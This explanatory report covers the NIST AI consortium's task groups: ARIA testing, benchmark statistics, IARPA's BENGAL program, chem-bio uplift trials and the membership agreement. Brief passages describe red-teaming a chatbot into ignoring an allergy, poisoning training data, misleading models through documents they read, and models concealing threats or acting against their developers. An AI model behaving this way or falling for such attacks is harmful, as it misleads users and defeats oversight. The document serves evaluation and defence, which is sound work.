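The annotation task group is to help develop a toolkit for ARIA. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) described the program's aim as improving assessments of risks and impacts "for the field of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST removed "safe" and "trustworthy" from the consortium's purpose two years later, but its staff still use "trustworthy". Schlenoff's 2026 slides list ARIA under measuring the trustworthiness of AI and include "trustworthy and responsible AI" among the renamed consortium's goals.

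In ARIA, each application goes through three kinds of test:

- In model testing, testers check whether the application can do what its developer claims.
- In red teaming, they try to make it misbehave.
- In field testing, people use it much as they would in ordinary life.

A meal-planning chatbot illustrates why NIST uses all three kinds of testing. Its developer says it accounts for allergies, and a model tester who asks for a dinner without nuts gets one. A red-teamer tries to persuade it that peanuts don't count as nuts. A field tester mentions a peanut allergy, discusses other things for a while and then asks for a dessert. If the chatbot no longer accounts for the allergy, the first two testers might miss the problem, because the model tester's question was too simple and the red-teamer was focused on tricking the chatbot.

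NIST tried the method in a pilot, ARIA 0.1. Five organizations submitted seven applications, which had to be text chatbots that could handle prompts of at least 512 characters. NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* lists three scenarios: TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. The scenarios stand in for more serious uses. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot has to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which resembles guarding confidential information, but a failure harms nobody. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the team chose impacts that could occur in many sectors, such as misinformation, harmful content and flawed reasoning.

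### How annotators' labels become scores

Human annotators read and label the conversations that the tests produce. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* gives three categories of label: dialogue dynamics, risk assessment and interaction style. If the meal planner recommends peanut butter to someone with an allergy, that is a risk. Dialogue dynamics might include whether the planner accepts the user's correction, and interaction style might include how confident it sounds. Amironesei contrasts this approach with "decontextualized" safety. An annotator who has read the whole conversation would see the problem with "add two spoonfuls of peanut butter", which a program that checks single sentences would miss.

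Annotators often disagree, and a simple percentage can hide how much. Two people each read 100 conversations and flag 10 as risky, but they have only five of those in common. They agree on the five and on the 85 that neither flagged, which makes 90%. But if each had flagged 10 at random, they would still agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

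(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0.44 is mediocre, and each annotator flagged only half of the items the other flagged. The two may have had poor instructions, or they may reasonably disagree about what is risky. Better instructions would solve only the first problem. Amironesei says that annotation in ARIA should account for the assessors' subjectivity, so it would be a mistake to discard every disagreement as an error.

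The testers also fill in questionnaires. NIST combines their answers with the annotators' labels in a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, using a method that *Branching Out* (2025) calls measurement trees. The labels and answers are at the bottom of the tree. Each level above summarizes the one below, for example by averaging, until a single number remains at the top. An evaluator can trace a bad score down the tree to see whether it came from red teaming or ordinary use.

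The choice of summary can change which application looks better. These are imagined scores for two meal planners, where 0 means no problems and 10 means severe ones:

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 1.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Planner B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Planner A has the better average score, but Planner B has the better worst score. A grocery chain whose customers mostly want to plan dinner might reasonably choose A. For a system that could help someone make a weapon, the worst score would be a better guide. NIST plans to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to take. That makes CoRIx more useful for internal decisions, but organizations that summarize their results differently can't compare scores directly. ARIA is not a certification program, so applications do not pass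 or fail.

NIST (2025) concluded from the pilot that the three kinds of test can produce both expert judgments and testers' impressions, and that the trees hold "great promise" for combining them. The pilot covered only seven applications, so it could show little more than that. A larger study would be needed to find out whether a good CoRIx score predicts fewer problems after release.

The report came out in November 2025, six months before the renaming, and the 2024 plan had already listed tools as a possible result of ARIA. The consortium's group for the annotation toolkit is new. A consortium could be useful for this work because its members include organizations that see different kinds of conversations and would notice different risks in them.

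### The open problems in evaluation

The task group on evaluation and measurement methods is to identify gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluation and rank them by priority. NIST has not published the ranking, but its staff and documents suggest several candidates.

Stevie Bergman, who heads applied systems at CAISI, said at a May 2026 event that organizations adopting AI need help evaluating which system suits them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said at the same event that developers often know how to measure a system but not how people will eventually use it, while the organizations that deploy it are often worse at measurement. GovCIO Media covered the event in *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

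Another is AI agents, for which Schlenoff says no consensus standards exist yet. But Dunietz warned against forgetting older systems. Most organizations still use predictive models, such as the one in the triage example, and standards writers had "barely" worked out how to evaluate them.

Researchers also have to test the evaluations themselves. In its GenAI program, NIST tests software that generates text or images against software that tries to detect it. If a detector does well, either the detector is good or the generators were weak, and testing it against a better generator helps to tell which. In a pilot with text, NIST found that machine-written summaries were becoming more like human writing but that detectors still worked reasonably well.

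The order of the list could affect what members work on. A bank might put the choice of products first, while a biosecurity group would probably prefer better ways to measure dangerous abilities. NIST says it will set the order with input from a range of organizations.

The group can build on CAISI's evaluation guidelines in the NIST AI 800 series, at least three of which predate the renaming. AI 800-2, the draft practices for automated benchmarks, is meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. AI 800-3 covers statistical models for evaluations, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release. In the earlier example of two laboratories that got different error rates for the same chatbot, a transparent report would have disclosed the prompts and the grading method, so that each could reproduce the other's result.

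### The uncertainty in a benchmark score

Statistical models are useful because the simple formula for a margin of error assumes that every answer is independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by asking an AI model the same question several times, since its answers can vary.

Take a benchmark of 200 questions that a model answers four times each. It gets 120 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time. On the other 40 it is right twice and wrong twice. Its score is (120 + 20) / 200 = 70%. There are three ways to calculate the margin of error:

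| Calculation | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Treat all 800 answers as independent | 3.2 points |
| Treat the 200 questions as a sample from a larger pool | 5.5 points |
| Treat these 200 questions as the only ones that matter | 1.8 points |

The first uses the simple formula, 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 800), and is wrong. A second answer to a question that the model always gets right adds almost no information about how it would do on other questions.

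The second gives each question one score, the share of its four answers that were right. These scores are 1, 0.5 or 0, and their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 0.40. The margin is 1.96 × 0.40 / √200, or 5.5 points. This is the right margin for a claim about the model's ability in the whole subject, if the 200 questions are a fair sample of it.

The third counts only the variation between repeated answers, which comes entirely from the 40 inconsistent questions. With four answers per question, the variance of each of these questions' average is about 0.083. The margin for the total score is therefore 1.96 × √(40 × 0.083) / 200, or 1.8 points. It measures how much the score would change if someone reran the same benchmark.

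A developer could truthfully publish "70%, plus or minus 1.8 points", and many readers would think it described the model's general ability. The calculation also helps with planning. Repeating the same 200 questions any number of times would leave the margin for the whole subject above 5 points. Asking 400 questions twice each would reduce that margin to about 4 points with the same 800 answers. Adding new questions is usually better than repeating old ones, though writing them takes more work.

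None of the three margins of error accounts for poorly chosen questions, such as those in the chatbot test, which were mostly about opening hours. NIST's July 2026 documentation draft has a field for margins of error, but it is optional in the default profile.

### The AI Technology Evaluation testbed

NIST launched a place to run such measurements two months after the renaming. AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, tests models on data that their developers have not seen. Organizations can offer a dataset and a task, in which case they learn how leading models perform on it, or they can submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which give the model images and text:

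| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The measures differ because they account for different kinds of error. Mean squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones. A detection cost function usually weights missed events and false alarms separately, since failing to detect a fire is worse than investigating a false alarm caused by steam.

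A large number of trials can also make a score look more precise than it is. If only 60 of the 3,000 public safety images showed an emergency, a model's miss rate would depend on those 60 alone, and a miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of 7.6 percentage points. NIST plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with every score, which should make such problems easier to see.

AITE is still small. NIST (2026) describes a four-phase road map that should eventually lead to hundreds of tests, but the program started with results from a single model, labeled "Example Model 1" in the overview. The evaluation period was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST also warns against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

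The consortium has no visible role in AITE. The road map, the overview and NIST's *FAQs* on the program don't mention the consortium, and the testbed has its own participation agreement. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division, part of the Information Technology Laboratory, runs the testbed. Any organization that accepts the rules can offer a suitable dataset for testing, whether or not it belongs to the consortium.

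## The task groups on intelligence analysis and on chemical and biological security

The other two task groups do the work closest to the "safety" in the consortium's old name. One, called BENGAL, works with an intelligence research agency on the problem of language models that mislead their users, leak secrets or are vulnerable to attack. The other works on ways to test whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

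### What IARPA wanted from BENGAL

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds risky research that could give US intelligence agencies a large advantage. It announced its BENGAL program (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) in autumn 2023, more than two years before NIST made it the subject of a task group. The agencies wanted language models to summarize large amounts of material in many languages, but could not rely on the results. In IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (2023), Tim McKinnon, who then managed the program, warned that models might conceal threats from their users. He also said that without safe ways to adopt the models, the agencies would miss a chance to do their work much better.

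The original plan, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), had four topics. NIST's 2026 description of the task group also names four problems, but they are not quite the same:

| IARPA's topic in 2023 | Example of the problem | Closest problem in NIST's description |
|---|---|---|
| Biases and diverse perspectives | A summary of a border clash leaves out one side's account | None |
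| Hallucinations and inferences | A model invents a troop movement | Flawed and inaccurate reasoning |
| Safe flow of information | A summary reveals who supplied a secret | Leaks of sensitive information |
| Imperfect or poisoned sources | A model repeats a planted story | Misinformation; susceptibility to attack |

IARPA considered it too restrictive to let a model state only what it can trace to a trusted document. This would prevent invented facts, but it would also block good inferences. Suppose one report mentions that a port has canceled its crane operators' leave, and another that four cargo ships have changed course toward it. Neither mentions a large delivery, but a competent analyst would suspect one. IARPA wants software that lets the model suggest the delivery and still catches an invented troop movement.

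Leaks are hard to prevent because harmless facts can together reveal a secret. Someone might ask an agency's chatbot when the caterers arrive, how many parking spaces are reserved and which road will be closed on Thursday, and work out that a foreign minister is visiting. IARPA asked for ways to estimate, from a series of questions, how likely it is that the user is seeking a particular secret. It also wanted ways to make a trained model "unlearn" specific information. It ruled out filters on the model's output for this purpose, presumably because the information would still be in the model and a differently worded question might retrieve it.

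When some sources are poisoned, a model has to judge which ones are reliable. If ten websites carry the same claim and nine copied it from the tenth, the claim has one source, and a model that counts ten will be far too confident in it. "Susceptibility to attack" covers more than planted stories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, or mislead the model later through a document it reads. A defense against one of these attacks may not stop the other.

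### How the program works

Each research team gets a year to show that its idea works, and IARPA can then add a second year for a full demonstration. In the 2023 plan, teams had to deliver early software and performance results in months 4, 7 and 10 of the first year. They had to design their own tests with numerical targets, and IARPA would not consider proposals whose tests others could not repeat. An independent team would check the results and try to install the software, which also had to work with different language models and their later versions.

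IARPA compared the intended product to a virus scanner. The comparison seems optimistic, since a scanner can look for known malicious code, and no one has a comparable list of everything a language model might get wrong. The teams also aren't allowed to see classified data, so they must test on a simulated setting where some users have access to secrets and others don't. A prototype could protect made-up secrets well and still fail with real ones.

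The program started late, and IARPA does not explain why. MeriTalk reported in 2024 that IARPA had chosen its teams and the two-year program had begun that year, but according to *BENGAL*, IARPA's current web page for the program, the two years begin in 2026. The lead organizations are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory does the independent testing.

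The fact sheet IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023) listed bias as its first topic and required that applications avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs". The current page omits both the topic and the requirement, although the program's name still includes "Bias Effects". The public documents don't explain the change. Perhaps none of the winning teams proposed to work on bias, or perhaps IARPA dropped the topic after the change of administration.

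### Early results

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), published in October, was one of the first results from BENGAL funding. Dugan is at the University of Pennsylvania, and most of the other researchers are at Google DeepMind. The team wanted a detector of AI-written text that shows the reasons for its verdicts. The most accurate detectors are usually neural networks whose decisions nobody can inspect, which is a problem for a student accused of cheating and for an analyst who has to defend a judgment about a source.

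The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A second AI model wrote a short description of each feature. To check a description, the researchers had the second model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents. They kept the features whose predicted and actual responses had a correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from them. A user can then see which features contributed most to a classification.

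The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts:

| Detector | Texts like those in training | Unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural detector | 99% | 53% |
| Detector based on grammar and punctuation | 36% | 34% |
| Detector with readable features | 81% | 89% |

The new detector is worse on familiar material but much better on unfamiliar material, which matters more to someone who has to judge new sources. Among 1,000 documents of which 100 are AI-written, it would catch 89 of those but also flag 45 of the 900 human-written ones, so about a third of the documents it flagged would be human-written. Because it uses features of a general language model, it explains its own decisions, not those of the detectors already in use. When Dugan and colleagues built a version from the ordinary detector itself, it had the same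 weakness as that detector and caught only 49% of the unfamiliar AI-written texts.

An intelligence agency could use such a tool to show that twenty "eyewitness" accounts probably came from a machine, but not to determine whether they were true, since both people and machines can write true or false statements.

A second paper from October, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), also received funding from BENGAL, as well as from the Pentagon's research agency. It is about teams of AI agents that come up with research ideas, a topic less clearly related to the program's problems.

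### What the consortium adds to BENGAL

NIST says its task group "will team with IARPA" to look for solutions that work at scale. But IARPA's page on the program doesn't mention NIST or the consortium, and IARPA had already chosen the topics, teams and tester by the time NIST announced the group. IARPA pays its teams, while consortium members work at their own expense.

Members could probably help most by offering a wider range of tests. A bank has to keep one department's information from another, and a hospital has to keep patients' records from most of its staff. If the leak detectors also worked in these settings, IARPA would have better grounds for trusting them with secrets that the researchers never saw. IARPA would have to share its prototypes with members, and neither agency has announced that this will happen.

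### The word "misinformation"

NIST announced a task group whose list of problems begins with misinformation, ten months after the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework.

The most likely explanation is that the word refers to two different things. Critics of the framework worried that a government agency was encouraging companies to decide what Americans may read or say. BENGAL concerns whether the government's own analysts are being fooled. A conservative who objects to such encouragement can still support BENGAL, and the same Action Plan also has NIST check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The instruction applied only to the framework, so NIST has not disobeyed it.

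NIST may also have adopted the vocabulary along with the program, since McKinnon spoke of "mis/disinformation" in 2023. This explanation is less convincing, because the word does not appear on IARPA's current page. An oversight is possible but not very likely either, because NIST repeated the description in its July FAQ, after two months in which someone could have objected.

The two meanings are harder to separate in software than in a memo. A program that rates the reliability of news organizations for an analyst could also rate American ones for anyone else. IARPA's 2023 plan included judging news organizations and individual content producers "from around the world". The administration could end up funding the kind of tool it objects to, depending on who uses it.

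### The restarted group on chemistry and biology

NIST said in May 2026 that it was "restarting" the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, but did not say when or why the group had stopped. The consortium had gone quiet in 2025, so the group may have paused along with the rest of it. NIST probably brought back this group in particular because the Action Plan calls for national security evaluations, which NIST takes to include chemistry and biology.

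The earlier work covered both specialized and general-purpose AI models. In October 2024 the safety institute asked the public for information on models built specifically for chemistry and biology, including possible benchmarks and ways to reduce security risks, according to FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models*. Two months later, consortium members presented their work on the misuse of foundation models, which are more general. A specialized model might predict a protein's shape, while a general one might explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner, so they need different tests. NIST has not said whether the new group will cover both kinds of model.

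The group's stated task is also more modest than before. In 2024 members were "identifying paths to advance the science" of evaluating misuse risks, whereas they are now to "share insights" on new approaches to measurement and evaluation.

A new international group has a similar task and has published a much more detailed plan. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a forum for evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the forum with Concordia AI. Participants may discuss only public information and may not share exact prompts or ways around a model's safeguards. NIST's group could share more because its members' agreements protect confidential information, but only if it limits dangerous details to a few vetted people.

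### How evaluators test for dangerous abilities

Most evaluations start with a set of questions written by specialists. Other specialists answer them to provide a baseline, and then the model takes the same test. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). However, a person who can get good answers from a model may still lack materials, equipment or practice. A low score is not conclusive either. NTI notes that the testers may have failed to get the best out of the model, for instance by setting its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max".

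Other tests measure safeguards, meaning whether a model refuses to help with something harmful. DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, partly tests this. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that government experts helped define its scope and question categories. A good test has to include legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless to chemists. A model that passes may still have the dangerous knowledge, since the test shows only that the model didn't provide it under those conditions.

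The most direct method is a controlled trial in which some people get AI and others don't. Researchers call the difference in their performance "uplift". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

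### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to a real laboratory. They ran the trial at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A statistician assigned 77 of them at random to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. (The random numbers came from a public NIST service, the Randomness Beacon.)

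Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks, including handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Together the tasks were a proxy for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

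That measure was completion of the three central tasks, and almost nobody in either group managed it:

| Result | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Same, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. Only the last row falls below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and it could be luck because there were many comparisons. But the AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62,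 so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

The trial was too small for how hard the tasks turned out to be. Its planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With a real rate of 6.6%, suppose that AI doubled the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance:

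n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.123 × 0.877) / (0.123 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

This is about four times the size of the actual trial, which was the largest of its kind. Few organizations could run such a study alone, but several could run the same tasks and combine their data if they agreed on the details first. Arranging this would be a good job for the consortium's group.

Several factors may explain the contrast with the computer-based trial. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not tell that they were wrong. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis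 than with physical work. It also notes that the effect may depend on the user's expertise, so a trial with novices is a poor guide to what a trained biologist could do with AI.

The result neither rules out danger nor estimates its level today. The participants had a laboratory and supplies ready for them, which made the tasks easier than a real project. But the trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies only to its mid-2025 models, which are well behind those of late 2026, and people have had more practice with AI since then. Even a good estimate of uplift would not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

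### Whether safety work stopped

The chemical and biological group is the best evidence that the government kept working on AI safety after dropping "safety" from the consortium's name. The consortium worked on chemical and biological security under Biden, and NIST revived the group by name under Trump. Inside the government, CAISI and the agencies on its testing taskforce also kept working on the subject.

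BENGAL is weaker evidence because IARPA started it, pays for it, and would presumably continue it without the consortium. The program is meant to let intelligence agencies use language models with confidence, so it fits the new emphasis on adoption at least as well as the old one on safety. It also shows that a program can survive while losing part of its subject, in this case bias.

The two groups deal with weapons, leaks and deception by adversaries, dangers that a national security official would recognize without any interest in AI safety as a field. Their survival is weak evidence of support for work on other dangers, such as a model that acts against its developers' wishes. IARPA came close to that subject in 2023, when it wrote that threats hidden in a model might arise accidentally in training or be put there deliberately by its designers, but its main concern was protecting analysts.

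Neither group appears to have published anything in the consortium's name since the renaming, and NIST has not disclosed how many people take part in either one, so it is unclear how much work the groups do.

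## The members' agreement and who has signed it

NIST has revised the members' agreement at least twice since President Trump returned to office, in March 2025 and in 2026. It does not appear to have published the agreement, although it has posted those of at least two other consortia. On the application page, NIST offers a template only to "qualifying applicants". Outsiders therefore know the March 2025 text from the press, and the 2026 amendment mostly from NIST's answers to members' questions.

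### The rewrite of March 2025

WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a new agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted. It also dropped work on tracing where digital content comes from and asked for less "ideological bias" in AI, a phrase from Trump's January executive order. A month later, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the order had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, raising the question of how Republican priorities would affect NIST's evaluations of powerful models. Whitford noted that friction between science and politics was not new at NIST.

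Ideological bias is reasonable to measure, at least in part. A laboratory could give a model 100 pairs of matching requests, such as one for a speech praising a Democratic senator and one for a speech praising a Republican. Suppose the model refuses only the Republican request in 12 pairs, refuses only the Democratic one in 4, and treats both requests alike in the other 84. A model with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the laboratory should test more pairs before alleging bias.

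Fairness researchers use the same kind of matched pairs to test for racial bias. They also know that the harder problem is deciding whether two requests really match. A model that describes two senators differently may be accurate, because their records can be very different. So NIST had stopped asking for the researchers who know best how to measure the kind of bias it wanted to reduce.

Some of the March 2025 changes lasted longer than others:

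| | Founding notice, 2023 | Agreement, March 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness as skills | Included | Removed | Still absent from the application page |
| Authenticating digital content | One of nine tasks | Removed | Back, as a focus area in the notice |
| Ideological bias | Not mentioned | Members asked to help reduce it | Not mentioned in the release, FAQ or application page |

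Content authentication probably came back because of the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which raised concerns about deepfakes in court. The current agreement may still mention ideological bias, though NIST's public pages for the consortium do not. It is also unclear how many members signed the March 2025 text, or whether it ever took effect.

NIST updated its public pages more slowly than the agreement, and a reader of its website in summer 2025 would not have learned that the terms had changed. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated on 5 June 2025, still described the goal as a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI", about three months after NIST removed "responsible AI" from the skills list. The same page refers to "effective and reliable" AI systems where the founding notice had "safe and trustworthy" ones, so someone may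 have edited one paragraph and missed another.

### Who has to sign the 2026 amendment

NIST wrote in its Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026 that existing members "may be asked to sign amendments", but in its press release the same day it wrote that they "must sign an amendment agreeing to the changes".

By the end of July, NIST had sent a draft to every original member whose agreement was still active, so the release is closer to what happened. The word "may" perhaps just left NIST free to skip some members. Neither document explains what happens to a member that refuses, but NIST could end that member's agreement or let it run out. An organization that joined in 2024 to work on AI safety therefore has to accept the new direction or risk losing its place.

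The person who signs the agreement must have the legal authority to bind the organization, which the researcher who leads its work often lacks. If the draft names a lead researcher who has since left, NIST tells the member to ask for a corrected draft instead of signing. A member that has changed its name must say whether a merger was the cause, and may have to send documents.

The agreement must name every person who takes part, including those who help informally or temporarily and those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. For example, a university that wants a graduate student to label chatbot conversations for a task group has to add the student to the agreement first, even if the work takes only an afternoon.

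The rule makes sense because NIST needs to know whose employee made an invention to settle the rights to it, and can hardly protect confidential results without knowing who has seen them. But the rule is hard on organizations with high turnover. NIST said it would handle changes to project teams in a separate amendment after the current round, and new people cannot start until both sides have signed. A member whose team had mostly left since 2024 could have signed promptly in August and still had few people to send to meetings.

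### How new members get in

An organization applies by stating the role it wants, its expertise and the data, models or products it would bring. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. Applicants should leave out trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in a letter of interest as proprietary. An applicant that has not chosen its team yet can type "UNKNOWN", but it will have to name everyone in the agreement later.

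NIST selects from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, but sending one does not guarantee membership. NIST says it received over 600 letters in the first round, between early November 2023 and 15 January 2024. At the end of 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members, about half the number of letters. The acceptance rate could have been higher than that, because some organizations may have sent more than one letter and others may have lost interest when they saw the agreement.

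In 2026 NIST "screened and verified" applicants under internal procedures before inviting them to sign, but it has not published the criteria. A rejected applicant may not learn whether the problem was its expertise, its owners or its home country.

The screening matters because NIST encourages organizations outside the United States to apply. At the launch in 2024, NIST wrote of working with organizations from "like-minded nations". The 2026 FAQ has no such condition and names no excluded country, so NIST presumably relies on the screening to keep out organizations from certain countries. A Chinese AI company could in theory send a letter, but NIST would be unlikely to accept it, given that CAISI looks for foreign influence in Chinese models. The October 2026 list includes Infosys of India, TELUS of Canada, the University of Genoa and Queen Mary University of London, but none of the well-known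 Chinese developers.

Only legal entities can join, so an independent researcher must either take part through an organization that names them or set up a company. NIST may offer a different kind of agreement to organizations that the law bars from signing a CRADA. The agreement for NIST's food safety consortium has the same exception and also provides for foreign government bodies, which the AI consortium's FAQ does not mention.

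### What members may say in public

The amendment limits members' public statements about the consortium to an approved three-sentence description. In the first sentence, the member states that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science. In the second, it states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and does not endorse any product or service used. The third refers readers to the two Federal Register notices. NIST says members should make no further statements and that it will take "appropriate action" against any that do, but does not specify the action.

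Taken literally, this is very strict. NIST was asked whether a member could put "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn or say it was excited to join, and neither phrase is in the approved text. Members may reshare public information, "but only if the original source is NIST", so sharing a newspaper article about the consortium would break the rule.

A member that wants to publish an opinion piece has to send the draft to NIST, whose membership staff and press office will "review and clear the request". NIST gives no deadline or criteria for the review. The requirement presumably covers only pieces about the consortium, since a company like Microsoft would not send the government everything it publishes, but NIST does not state this in its FAQ.

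Members publicized their membership more freely in 2024. NVIDIA's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* described membership as part of the company's effort to advance "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* quoted a statement to NIST by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said he was "enthusiastic about being part of this consortium".

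NVIDIA's post also shows why an agency might want such a rule. It opened with a picture of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for keeping chatbots within set limits. NVIDIA did not claim that NIST had approved the software, but a hurried customer could easily get that impression. A less scrupulous company might advertise its hiring software as "developed with the NIST AI Consortium" after attending two meetings. NIST's reputation is valuable because the agency does not sell it. NIST cannot check hundreds of members' advertisements one by one, but with one approved text, it only has to check whether the words match.

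Confidentiality is another reason. NCCoE's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, the template agreement used by NIST's cybersecurity center, no longer protects a member's information as proprietary once it becomes public through no fault of NIST. If the AI agreement works the same way, one company's careless post could end the protection for a competitor's test results.

The rule on endorsements is probably older than the Trump administration. The approved description contains the phrase "measurements and methodologies", which NIST used in its 2023 founding notice for methods to promote "trustworthy AI and its responsible use". The 2026 notice usually uses "techniques and metrics" instead, which suggests that NIST took a sentence from the Biden years and replaced the ending.

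Other NIST documents also address endorsement. NIST's *General Terms and Conditions* (2004), which applied to companies receiving its technology grants, had an article on "Use of Name or Endorsements". NIST's *Commercial Product Disclaimer* states that mention of a product on its web pages is not a recommendation. The usual terms on members' names favor the agency. The food safety agreement lets NIST display a member's name as it likes, and another consortium's agreement contains the same sentence. This is some evidence of a common approach to publicity, but it does not establish that these groups must also submit their opinion pieces.

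The ordinary reasons do not justify the whole rule, though. NIST could forbid members to claim its endorsement or disclose other members' information, and still let them say which task group they belong to, or that they think the group is wasting its time. The LF AI & Data article on the five original working groups, one of the few accounts members gave of the consortium's early work, would now need clearance. A fair housing group that wanted to argue in a newspaper that the consortium neglects discrimination would have to send its draft to the agency it was criticizing. A member who told a reporter about a text like the one of March 2025 would be breaking the agreement, as NIST describes it.

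This is hard to reconcile with the founding notice, in which NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". A consortium with a single spokesperson can still be open if the spokesperson is, but NIST has published little about this one. Under the new terms, it will give the complete list of activities to members, who may not share it.

The rule seems to leave members free to publish their own research and to comment on NIST's drafts. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is on the October list, publicly criticized the agency's July 2026 draft on documenting AI models. Criticism of a published draft probably doesn't count as a statement about the consortium. It is unclear whether smaller groups with fewer lawyers are as confident about what the rule allows.

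### Counting the members

NIST updated its public list of members on 20 October 2026. The list has 190 entries but slightly fewer members, because Duquesne University and the state universities at Albany and Buffalo each appear twice. Kaiser, the health insurer, and KPMG, the accounting firm, share a line although they are separate organizations.

Danaher, "formerly DH Diagnostics", and Beckman Coulter, a Danaher company, are probably also the same member. The 2024 list puts Beckman Coulter between Deloitte and Digimarc, where DH Diagnostics would go alphabetically. With these corrections, there are 187 members, about a third fewer than the "more than 280" NIST gave in May 2026 and over 100 fewer than at the December 2024 meeting.

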